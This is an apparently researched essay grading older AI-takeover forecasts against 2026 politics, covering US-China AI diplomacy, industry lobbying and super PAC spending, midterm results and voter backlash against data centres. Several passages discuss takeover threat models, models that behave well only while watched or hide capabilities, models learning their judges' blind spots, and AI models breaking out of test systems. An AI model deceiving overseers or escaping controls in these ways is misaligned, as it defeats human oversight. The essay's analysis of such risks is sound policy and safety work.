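There is also a risk that two rival international AI bodies will form instead of one. China has proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South. Around the same time, officials at a G7 meeting suggested an American-led coalition to shape AI rules. Each body could set standards for its own members but could not monitor the other's leading companies.

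### First steps or cheap talk?

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Even a handful of major governments couldn't stop others from building AGI (Yudkowsky's forecast) | Untested | No group of governments has tried |
| The US and China are in a full chip battle by 2024 (Kokotajlo's forecast) | Partly held | It began in 2022, and Washington later relaxed some controls |
| An international agency tracks AI projects and acts against dangerous ones (Karnofsky's assumption) | Untested | No such agency exists, but his scenario starts only when transformative AI is within a year |

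An optimist can say that the United States and China have gone from one awkward meeting in Geneva to a standing dialogue and an incident channel in just over two years, without a catastrophe forcing them to. Nuclear diplomacy was slower. The IAEA opened in 1957, twelve years after the first atomic bombs were dropped. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline and signed the first treaty limiting nuclear tests in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had nearly led to war.

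A pessimist can answer that states sign statements because doing so requires them to give up nothing. The test ban was also easier to verify than AI agreements are. Seismographs and air samples could reveal many of the forbidden explosions, whereas a dangerous training run looks from outside like any other work in a data centre. Karnofsky's monitoring features for chips might make such runs detectable, but no rival states have agreed to use them.

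The meetings so far can hardly settle whether they are first steps toward coordination or empty talk, because people on both sides would have predicted them. To use invented numbers, a reader might start at even odds and give several years of unenforceable statements a probability of 0.8 if the meetings are first steps and 0.9 if they are empty talk. Seeing those statements would then lower the reader's probability of "first steps" only from 0.50 to 0.47.

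Suppose one government uses the incident channel to report a serious failure that the other didn't know about. If the chance of that in a given year is 0.3 under "first steps" and 0.05 under "cheap talk", such a report would raise the probability of "first steps" to 0.84. A year without one would lower it only to 0.40. One such report would therefore be stronger evidence than all the declarations.

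Other events would be about as informative. The pessimists' case would be weaker if one government let the other's experts test an unreleased model, or if both accepted a limit that costs their companies money and kept to it through the next dispute over chips. It would be stronger if an AI system from one country attacked networks in the other and the affected government first read about it in the press, as the European lawmaker did after the break-in at Hugging Face.

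None of this would refute Yudkowsky's claim that an agreement among the major powers would not be enough because somebody outside it would build AGI anyway. That claim depends on how widely the means of building AGI spread, and the record on this gives some reason for hope, unlike his 2021 picture of home hobbyists. Training the leading models takes vast numbers of chips, a single Taiwanese company makes most of the best ones, and a single Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing them. A few governments could therefore control the supply if they agreed to. But each level of ability costs less to reach every year, and Chinese companies publish strong models that anyone can download.

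Soares's view, that governments would not respond sensibly even to a visible accident, is easier to test, and the next chance is the G20 summit that Trump hosts in Florida in mid-December. Trump and Xi said in September that they intended to attend each other's summits, according to China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). In Florida they could put Bessent's agreement in writing, define "involved", and name the officials who will answer the incident line.

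## Did anyone foresee the AI industry and voters as political forces?

Domestic politics can also undo any agreement between Washington and Beijing. AI companies lobby and fund campaigns, and voters can remove the officials who signed it. Few of the takeover scenarios give either group much of a role.

### Lobbyists and voters in the old texts

Christiano came closest to foreseeing the lobbying. *What failure looks like* describes captured regulators and an early loss of human control that looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying against the public interest. He added that there might be large populist campaigns for reform, but they would generally be badly aimed. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, regulators in some fields adopt policies that lobbyists push with the help of machine learning. People are frightened, but they also get beautiful new homes and great products, and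 gradually go numb to warnings.

These remarks take up a sentence or less each, and neither story includes a company that lobbies over the rules for AI itself.

Tegmark's Omega Team goes much further and steers whole elections, but it hides its AI, so voters never get to object to it. Kokotajlo expected technology companies to shape public opinion, with AI more as a tool of persuasion than as the subject of debate. In Critch's scenario, it is already too late for a shutdown when citizens want one. In Hobbhahn's, the public demands regulation, though only in the 2030s, and the resulting laws achieve almost nothing. Yudkowsky's basement scenario and Cotra's Magma scenario include no politics.

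Several writers foresaw weak regulators or an uneasy public. They did not foresee that the AI industry would openly spend tens of millions of dollars on elections to decide who writes its rules, or that it would split into rival camps over what those rules should be.

The earliest writers had no AI industry to describe. The field's habits also played a part, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 essay in Transformer, a publication about AI and politics. It argues that people who worked on AI safety kept the public out on purpose because they feared that publicity might set off a race to build superintelligence. They preferred to deal directly with researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach. People who saw politics that way would naturally write stories about engineers and officials. The essay calls for a mass movement, so it may overstate how closed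 the field was. But 17 prominent AI safety experts, surveyed about two years earlier, also named insularity as one of the community's main mistakes.

### The growth of lobbying

Federal lobbyists in the United States must file regular reports on their clients and subjects. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, written for the consumer group Public Citizen, used these reports to count the lobbyists who mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres at least once in a year.

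| Year | Lobbyists who reported work on AI | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11% |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% |

Before 2023, scenario writers had no trend in the lobbying figures to extend. Over the next three years, the number of lobbyists rose by 168%, and the number of clients rose from just over 300 to more than 1,000. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, hired 91 of these lobbyists in 2025, more than Microsoft (63) or Meta (55). Companies and their trade groups did 82% of the hiring.

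The table exaggerates how much effort goes into AI, because someone who mentions it once counts as much as someone who works on nothing else. Many of the clients are hospitals, retailers or banks, and some clients oppose the AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to protect its members' copyrights, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Clients of all kinds paid lobbying firms almost $130 million that year for work that included AI, not counting the companies' own staff.

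Anthropic and OpenAI started with small lobbying budgets and increased them quickly. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* report, gives federal lobbying figures for the first half of 2026. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much the same as in earlier years. By the second quarter, Anthropic was spending more than the chip maker Nvidia, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*.

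Lobbying spending rose again in the third quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

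### Jobs in government

Some people from the industry worked in the White House, so they didn't need to lobby it. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, is a venture capitalist. Sriram Krishnan left the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to become a White House adviser on AI policy. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had been a manager at Scale AI, which prepares training data. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, also advises the president.

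Andreessen Horowitz had a former partner in the White House, a founder the president listened to, and 42 lobbyists working on AI in 2025. Its founders also became the largest known donors to a new election fund.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) describes how Trump dropped the custom of limiting donations to his inauguration, and how the AI industry joined other companies in giving millions. The center, which wants much tighter limits on political money, calls this an invitation to bribery. Bloomberg Government reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna later gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump.

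Under Biden, a different kind of person had moved from the AI industry into government. In April 2024 the American AI Safety Institute appointed Christiano, who had once worked at OpenAI and had written about captured regulators, as its head of AI safety. His job was to test the industry's models. Experience in an AI company can therefore make an official more worried about takeover as well as more friendly to business.

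### Two networks with opposite aims

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. The cryptocurrency industry worked out how to use super PACs for a single business cause. Its network, Fairshake, raised a huge amount of money before the 2024 elections, spent heavily against candidates who wanted strict rules for the industry, and supported friendly candidates in both parties. AI companies and investors then copied the method and used it against each other.

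| Network | Main funders | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, from August 2025 | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, with $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws |
| Public First, from a few months later | Anthropic and people close to it, including $1 million from Dario Amodei | Stronger safeguards |
| Meta's own committees, from August 2025 | Meta | State politicians who favour the AI industry |

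Leading the Future also tries to make an example of lawmakers who push state AI rules (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). Meta concentrated on elections in the states, where politicians were writing most of the American AI rules. It set up one committee for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for the rest of the country.

Anthropic's part is harder to classify. It gave millions to a nonprofit connected with Public First on condition that the group not spend the money on elections. This keeps Anthropic's own money out of campaigns, though it may free other donors' money for them. Public First's aims match the binding rules that Amodei was publicly calling for by the autumn, and those rules would also apply to Anthropic's competitors.

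According to the Campaign Legal Center, AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors, before the 2026 midterms. AI super PACs spent much less on races for Congress, $79 million across 68 seats.

### The race for New York's 12th District

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* for the Intercept, calculated from federal records that the two big networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) on one man.

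Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026 and lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Her figures add up to slightly more than the Intercept's. Bores lost even though nearly twice as much AI money was spent for him as against him. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress without getting an opponent of regulation in his place.

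The defeat didn't stop the next state law either, since Illinois enacted its own the following month.

### November

The networks cut back their spending after the primaries. By 29 October, five days before the general election, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge quotes Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, who thought the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in seats its candidates were certain to win.

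The AI industry's largest spending on a close race was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to the industry put $4.8 million into supporting Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

Many reports gave a much larger sum, $250 million, for "crypto and AI" together, but about $170 million of that came from cryptocurrency groups. The writer Molly White, whose Tech Influence Watch tracks both industries, found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) that the side backed by their money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the next morning. Her list of the nine makes it possible to separate AI money from crypto money.

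| Race lost | AI money on the losing side | Crypto money on the losing side |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, Senate | None listed | Over $64 million |
| South Carolina, Senate | Nearly $4.1 million | None listed |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million | $810,000 |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 | Over $200,000 |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 | None listed |
| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 | $700,000 |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 | None listed |
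| Wisconsin, 1st District | None listed | $1.9 million |
| Texas, Senate | None listed | $1.4 million |
| Total | About $7 million | About $69 million |

AI groups supplied only about a tenth of the money behind these losing campaigns. The most expensive failure of the night was a crypto campaign to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate.

The AI money spent on the losing side also came from more than one camp. Public First spent the $960,000 in Alabama on a Republican primary candidate who lost in November. Much of the rest came from the Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that ran an advertisement in Kansas promoting AI and warning that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit. The side that favours regulation had one clear success in Colorado, where Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans, who lost his seat.

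These results suggest that a few million dollars from AI groups didn't save candidates in a bad year for their party. They can't show that AI money repels voters, because Democrats won control of Congress and most of the losing candidates on White's list were Republicans who might have lost anyway.

### How the industries explained the result

Fairshake, the crypto network, told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's money went on candidates who lost.

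The AI networks were much less successful. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, although Brockman, his own company's president, was among the biggest donors. After the vote, Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", referring to its rivals, but Bores, the candidate it had spent the most on, lost.

A better defence of the spending is that supporting a candidate in a safe seat may make the winner more willing to listen afterwards, even though it doesn't change who wins. White thinks much of the crypto industry's power in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of its money, and that this fear will now fade. If she is right, fear of Leading the Future, which finished the campaign with just over $20 million left, will fade too. But a member of Congress who took its money in a safe seat has no reason to regret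 it, and the effect on votes about AI won't be visible until the new Congress holds some.

### What voters objected to

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to Political Wire's "Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure" (November 2026). The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's "Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects" (November 2026).

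The national mood was also hostile, though 40 out of 41 overstates it because measures like these reach the ballot in places where people are already angry. In a Gallup poll, 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their own area, mainly because of concerns about the environment and their quality of life. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concluded that anger about data centres also helped shape important races for Congress.

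Many Americans dislike AI itself, not only the buildings. In AP-NORC's "Most adults think AI is developing too fast" (October 2026), 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data's "No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI" (November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. The backlash isn't worldwide. In Ipsos's 32-country survey, "Global Attitudes on AI 2026", people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

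How many of these people fear a takeover depends on the question. Our World in Data includes a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, far more than the older scenarios would suggest. But Transformer reports that when the research group Seismic polled people in 2025 about a list of worries, existential risk came last in every demographic group. It is easy to tell a pollster that something is worrying, but people given a list have to compare it with worries about their jobs and their children. The two polls are also a year apart, and AI models broke out of several companies' test systems in between.

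The election can't settle the matter. People who voted against a data centre may have feared superintelligence, higher electricity bills or noise, and the vote counts don't show which. In Manhattan, the only race where both networks fought at length over frontier AI, the two leading candidates agreed that AI needed safety rules.

People who fear a takeover disagree about whether to join this movement. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres concern the "symptoms" of a few unaccountable companies holding too much power, and that people worried about existential risk need these allies to get it onto the agenda at all. The commentator Anton Leicht thinks a broad movement would end up dropping existential risk, and that popular demands such as data-centre bans don't necessarily make good policy. Events in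 November give Leicht's view some support, since none of the successful complaints was about losing control of AI.

Others have changed their minds. In 2021 Yudkowsky doubted that campaigners could steer public fear, but in February 2026 he and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders, a prominent critic of billionaires, at MIRI's offices.

### Where the money worked

The clearest sign of the AI industry's political success is congressional inaction. In 2024, lawmakers and lobbyists cited the lack of movement on federal AI bills as proof that the lobbying had succeeded, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. Tanglis and O'Grady drew the same conclusion in 2026. The current Congress has at least 99 bills on AI and has passed none on the safety of frontier models.

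This evidence is weaker than it looks, because lobbyists have every reason to take credit when bills fail, and Congress fails to pass most bills on most subjects. Some of the money also supports regulation, including Public First's $15 million in Manhattan. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, was therefore wrong when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

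The clearer cases each involve one official and a few people with access to that official. Hochul weakened the RAISE Act under pressure from the technology industry, and Trump weakened his June order after Sacks reportedly raised concerns. In both cases the pressure came before the change, but nobody can be sure that it caused the change.

The industry did worse in large public votes. The Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws almost unanimously. Voters rejected data centres almost everywhere they could, and they ignored Leading the Future's advice in South Carolina. So far, the companies have been better at weakening rules than at preventing them, and much better at influencing officials than at influencing the public.

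| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Companies capture their regulators (Christiano, 2019) | Partly held | They weakened several rules and supplied officials, but couldn't stop the state laws |
| Populist campaigns for reform are badly aimed (Christiano, 2019) | Partly held | Voters got what they wanted on data centres, which leaves the rules for training models untouched |
| The public demands AI rules in the 2030s (Hobbhahn) | Partly held | Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast in 2026 |
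| Technology companies use AI to shape public opinion (Kokotajlo) | Failed so far | Opinion turned against the companies, though covert propaganda is hard to measure |

The omission matters to the plots because lobbyists could make Magma more dangerous by softening the laws that might have exposed Alex, and voters could get in Magma's way without knowing that Alex exists. Training and running models takes enormous data centres, and a company that can't get permission to build them has to wait, pay more or go elsewhere. One town's refusal probably just moves a building to the next county, but refusals in dozens of towns at once are harder to avoid. When AI shares fell sharply two days after the election, investors worried, among other things, that the Democrats' victory would slow the construction of data centres, Reuters reported in "Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day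 in a year" (November 2026).

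## Do the misses weaken the case for AI takeover?

The older writers misjudged governments and mostly left out lobbyists and voters, so a reader might suspect that they were wrong about the ending too. Matthew Barnett made a careful version of this argument in November 2023, starting from the assumption of an inattentive humanity:

1. Many takeover stories work only if society fails to notice the danger or does little about it.
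2. In 2023 society noticed and began to act.
3. The response will grow with the danger, because people think ahead and often listen to experts, AI improves visibly over years, and people naturally care whether it kills them.
4. Governments and companies will therefore solve some of the problems that worry safety researchers, perhaps including deceptive models, without a special effort by people who fear a takeover.

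Barnett concluded that those people should concentrate on problems that others would neglect, such as a slow drift in the values of future AI systems. To conclude that a takeover is also less likely, a reader has to believe that the problems society will now solve were a large part of the danger.

Fewer takeover stories depend on society's inattention than it seems. Yudkowsky's basement scenario does, but in Christiano's 2021 story people notice almost everything and regulate for years, and the machines still end up in control. A takeover story requires society's response to fail, and inattention is only one way that can happen.

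The second step was right about 2023, and events in 2026 give the third some support. After Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could hack, Trump signed an order that Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called a marked change from his largely hands-off approach. But politicians also respond to electoral advantage. That summer, Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* predicted that a federal bill on frontier AI would fail, partly because House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a win before the midterms.

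The fourth step is the hardest to check because we can't observe how 2023 would have gone without the people Barnett wanted to redirect, who did much of the work he credited to society. They organised the extinction statement, and one of them, Christiano, went to test models for the American government.

Barnett later gave a technical reason for optimism as well. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he argued that judging work is usually easier than producing it, so people should be able to tell whether an AI slightly smarter than they are is behaving badly, and reward it accordingly. That AI can then help them judge the next one. But in Cotra's story, the model learns its judges' blind spots. If she is right that this would happen, each AI in the chain could pass its own faults to the next.

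### How much can attention help?

Whether the misses weaken the case for AI takeover depends on how hard it is to make a powerful AI safe. Three possibilities, with invented numbers, illustrate this. If the problem is easy, companies solve it while making products that work, and there is no risk of takeover. If it is manageable, the risk is 80% when governments ignore AI, 50% when their attention comes and goes, and 20% when they respond steadily. If it is too hard for ordinary regulation, the risk is 90% whichever of these they do.

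| Reader | Easy | Manageable | Too hard | Risk if governments ignore AI | Risk if attention comes and goes | Risk if they respond steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 60% | 30% | 10% | 33% | 24% | 15% |
| Undecided | 30% | 40% | 30% | 59% | 47% | 35% |
| Pessimist | 0% | 10% | 90% | 89% | 86% | 83% |

A steady response lowers the undecided reader's estimate by 24 points and the pessimist's by only 6. Barnett and MIRI could therefore read the same news in 2023 and still disagree about the danger almost as much as before. The news should have had the most effect on people who thought the problem was hard but solvable with good rules.

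The misses might also count against the writers' judgement in general, but that is only a weak reason for some caution about their technical claims. Someone who forecasts politics badly can still forecast technology well. When Spicer graded Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, the claims about technology did better than the claims about society.

### Cotra's premises

Cotra argued that if companies race forward and make only a naive safety effort, the easiest path to transformative AI probably ends in a takeover. Real companies have done more about safety than Magma, the fictional company in her scenario, but that doesn't refute her claim about what would happen if they raced forward with only a naive effort.

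A miss can still make Cotra's argument matter less. Suppose a reader thinks a takeover is 70% likely if both premises are true, and lowers the chance that both are true from 60% to 40%. The risk from her scenario then falls from 42% to 28%. Her argument gives no estimate of the risk in the other 60% of cases, where companies are more careful than Magma but perhaps not careful enough.

This defence works only for people who treat the argument as conditional. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Peter Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, cites Cotra among its sources for the view that losing control is the "default" outcome if people build superintelligence soon. Anyone who uses her essay this way has to show that her premises describe the real companies. The record is mixed, since companies have kept training stronger models but have looked much harder for deception than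 Magma did.

Cotra's title begins "Without specific countermeasures", which is a good standard for judging what governments have done. Publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident within 72 hours helps, but neither is a specific countermeasure against a model that behaves well only while people are watching.

### Yudkowsky's technical obstacle

In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky said that everybody would die "even if the social situation were vastly improved". A participant then asked why a few cooperating projects couldn't build a safe AGI and use it to stop everyone else. He replied that such an AI would have to work in areas as dangerous as designing nanotechnology, and that nobody could make it safe before the next group caught up. He also said that some later groups would build AGI because it seemed "super neat" or profitable and they wouldn't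 expect it to destroy the world.

If this is right, the old scenarios' mistakes about governments change very little. Better governments would cause some delay, but Yudkowsky asked what the delay would be for, "if we all die at the end". He also feared that if somebody made a technical breakthrough, a frightened public might block the one project able to use it.

In its later work, MIRI is still pessimistic about the technical problem but reaches a different conclusion about politics. Barnett and Scher think that understanding AI well enough to build superintelligence safely could take decades, so they want governments to build MIRI's "off switch" and use it to halt frontier AI together. They too think a two-year delay would be nearly useless, but that a halt lasting decades would give researchers time to solve the problem.

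The main change since 2021 is in how long governments might hold everyone back. In the chat, Yudkowsky hoped for a couple of years at best. Eighteen months later he called in *Time* for a worldwide ban. MIRI's plan requires far more from governments than Matthew Barnett's did, which makes it much more vulnerable to a reversal like the one in 2025.

### Slow laws and short-lived orders

Barnett's third step relies on AI improving visibly over years. Other writers expect a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from matching people at research to far surpassing them within months. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds an AI that codes better than any person by March 2027 and a superintelligence nine months later. By comparison, New York's RAISE Act will take more than eighteen months to come into force after the legislature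 passed it.

Presidents can move faster than legislatures. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after its release, but officials were reacting to a public product. In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself, and only a few dozen American officials know what they can do. Britain's AI institute learns nothing, because OpenBrain promised to share models before "deployment" and counts only outside releases as deployment.

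The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, estimated in early 2026 that a takeoff might begin in 2028 and take about two years, which would be long enough for a law like New York's. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved their dates for automated coding about a year and a half earlier because coding models had improved faster than they expected. The record since 2023 can't show how governments would handle a takeoff of months, because they have had years to respond to each stage so far.

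A quick government response helps only while it stays in force. Biden's order lasted 448 days, and another 498 days passed before Trump signed an order on testing models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) calls this "a full circle", though the new review is voluntary and concerns only hacking. Federal reporting rules for the largest training runs existed for 47% of the time between the two signings, so if a dangerous model had appeared at a random moment in that period, the rules would more likely than not have been missing.

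Barnett has two answers to this. First, state and European laws survived the change of president. Second, the timing of danger and regulation is linked, because a frightening model leads governments to bring the rules back. The second answer works for visible dangers, such as those of Mythos, but not well for a model that hides its capabilities.

### Later scenarios and their governments

Scenario writers after 2023 gave governments much larger roles. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in the chapter *IV. The Project* of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, saw 2023 as the early stage of a mobilisation. He thought "a couple more" years like it would lead to the US government running AGI development by 2027 or 2028.

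Aschenbrenner's model for the government's response to AI was Covid. In February 2020 hardly anyone in authority took the virus seriously, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had voted to spend trillions. The atomic bomb took the same course more slowly. Einstein warned the president in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his early research, and the full effort began in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expected the government's AI project to look like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, with companies agreeing more or less voluntarily to merge. He stressed that he was predicting what would happen, whether or not it was good.

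*AI 2027* takes the idea further, month by month. In February 2027 the president considers nationalising OpenBrain, but advisers from the technology industry tell him it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". China then steals OpenBrain's model. By August the White House has plans to hand rivals' data centres to OpenBrain, bomb Chinese ones, and shut down a rogue AI. In October somebody leaks a memo about signs that OpenBrain's newest model is working against the company. Congress issues subpoenas, and officials join company executives on an Oversight Committee.

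*AI 2027* then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and humans keep control. In the other, the committee carries on and the machines take over. In the short version, however, OpenBrain makes the choice, which suggests uncertainty about how much the government's seats would matter.

This is the most important change for Barnett's argument. In the bad ending of *AI 2027*, the government has been briefed for months and fears rogue AI, but it presses on because a Chinese company is two months behind. A reader can accept everything Barnett wrote about attention and still find this plot believable.

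In the MIRI agenda, Barnett and Scher make a similar point by rating four ways governments might respond to advanced AI on each of four dangers.

| Government response | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build an off switch, then halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project races to build AI first | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much like 2025 | High | High | Mid | Mid |
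| Countries deter each other by threatening sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The ratings are the judgement of two people who strongly favour the first option. Still, they give a national project and light regulation the same risk of loss of control, even though a national project takes far more government attention. Attention lowers that risk only if governments use it to slow AI down, and it can raise the risk of war.

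### Published grades for the government forecasts

Reviewers have mostly graded these works on what AI can do. The few verdicts on governments are much thinner.

| Claim | Reviewer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An American government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 (Aschenbrenner) | Edison, June 2026 | Open |
| The same claim | AGI Friday, 2025 | No verdict |
| The Pentagon expands contracts with the leading company in late 2026 (*AI 2027*) | FutureSearch, April 2026 | A parallel, from July 2025 |
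| Officials plan to use the Defense Production Act in 2027 (*AI 2027*) | FutureSearch, April 2026 | A parallel, from early 2026 |
| China starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 (*AI 2027*) | Traders on Manifold | 9% chance |
| Government behaviour in 2025 (*AI 2027*) | AI Futures Project, early 2026 | No grade |

*Situational Awareness* (Edison, 2026), a scorecard written partly with AI, lists in advance what would change four of its verdicts, but includes no such test for the government project. The one prediction it marks "wrong" bears indirectly on that project. Aschenbrenner expected open models to fall far behind, leaving America with secrets worth guarding, but they were three to six months behind the best closed models. A secret national project gains less if a rival can download nearly the same ability months later. A commenter replied that the gap was still wide enough to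 keep an arms race going.

AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025) objected to the framing instead of grading the forecast. It argued that treating AGI like a nuclear weapon makes countries race harder, which leaves less time to work out how to control it.

FutureSearch's review was the most favourable to the government claims, but its author admitted having no way to measure how many details were right. The scenario also matches events less closely than it first appears to. In it, the Pentagon and the leading company draw steadily closer, and staff who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs because officials fear leaks. In reality, the Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic and then fell out with it. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the whole company a "supply chain risk", a term the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries.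 A federal judge, Rita Lin, blocked the label and called it illegal retaliation for the company's speech.

The Defense Production Act match has the same weakness. Officials in the scenario want to use the law to give rivals' computers to the leading company, while the Pentagon threatened to use it to make Anthropic drop its safeguards.

A closer match came a month after the FutureSearch review, when Trump postponed his AI order. Sacks and other technology leaders had called him, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. This closely resembles the scene with the goose, but it happened nine months earlier. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario and summarized it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, also expected Washington to start taking AI seriously in early 2027, perhaps after seeing what it could do in cyberwarfare.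 Washington did so in the spring of 2026, because of what Mythos could do in cyberwarfare.

Bettors in Manifold's prediction market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* gave the claim about China only a 9% chance. FutureSearch also noted that China's absence was the main difference between the past year's events and the story.

### Did the later writers overcorrect?

It is too early to judge Aschenbrenner's forecast of when a state project would begin. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and the project to be under way by 2028. No such project exists as of December 2026, though there is pressure for one. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) mentions that a commission advising Congress on China formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, and the paper itself draws on a year of research into how to run one securely.

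The later writers do seem to have overcorrected in their picture of government. In both accounts, Washington starts taking AI seriously and never stops. The real government started in 2023, backed away in 2025 and then partly returned. Aschenbrenner has Congress paying trillions for the project, but the real Congress couldn't agree on a testing bill. American politics in *AI 2027* is almost entirely federal, though the states wrote most of the binding American rules.

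The Oversight Committee also depends on one company being well ahead, so that officials on a single board can control the frontier. *AI 2027* puts OpenBrain three to nine months in front. The AI Futures Project's own review found a lead of zero to two months among the top American companies, so a committee at one company would oversee only part of the frontier. A later scenario, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, allows for this by putting military and intelligence staff into three companies.

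Forecasts like these may also influence the events they describe. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that a topic becomes a security matter when influential people persuade others to treat it as one, and that Aschenbrenner's account does this with AI while being too pessimistic about international cooperation. Vice President Vance has read one such forecast, *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

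In July 2026 Kokotajlo, Larsen and four colleagues turned from predicting what governments would do to advising them. They proposed that the United States, China and other powers agree to a verified slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Under the proposal, AI companies would be open about everything except the models themselves. Kokotajlo told Axios that such advice was worth giving even to people who would probably ignore it.
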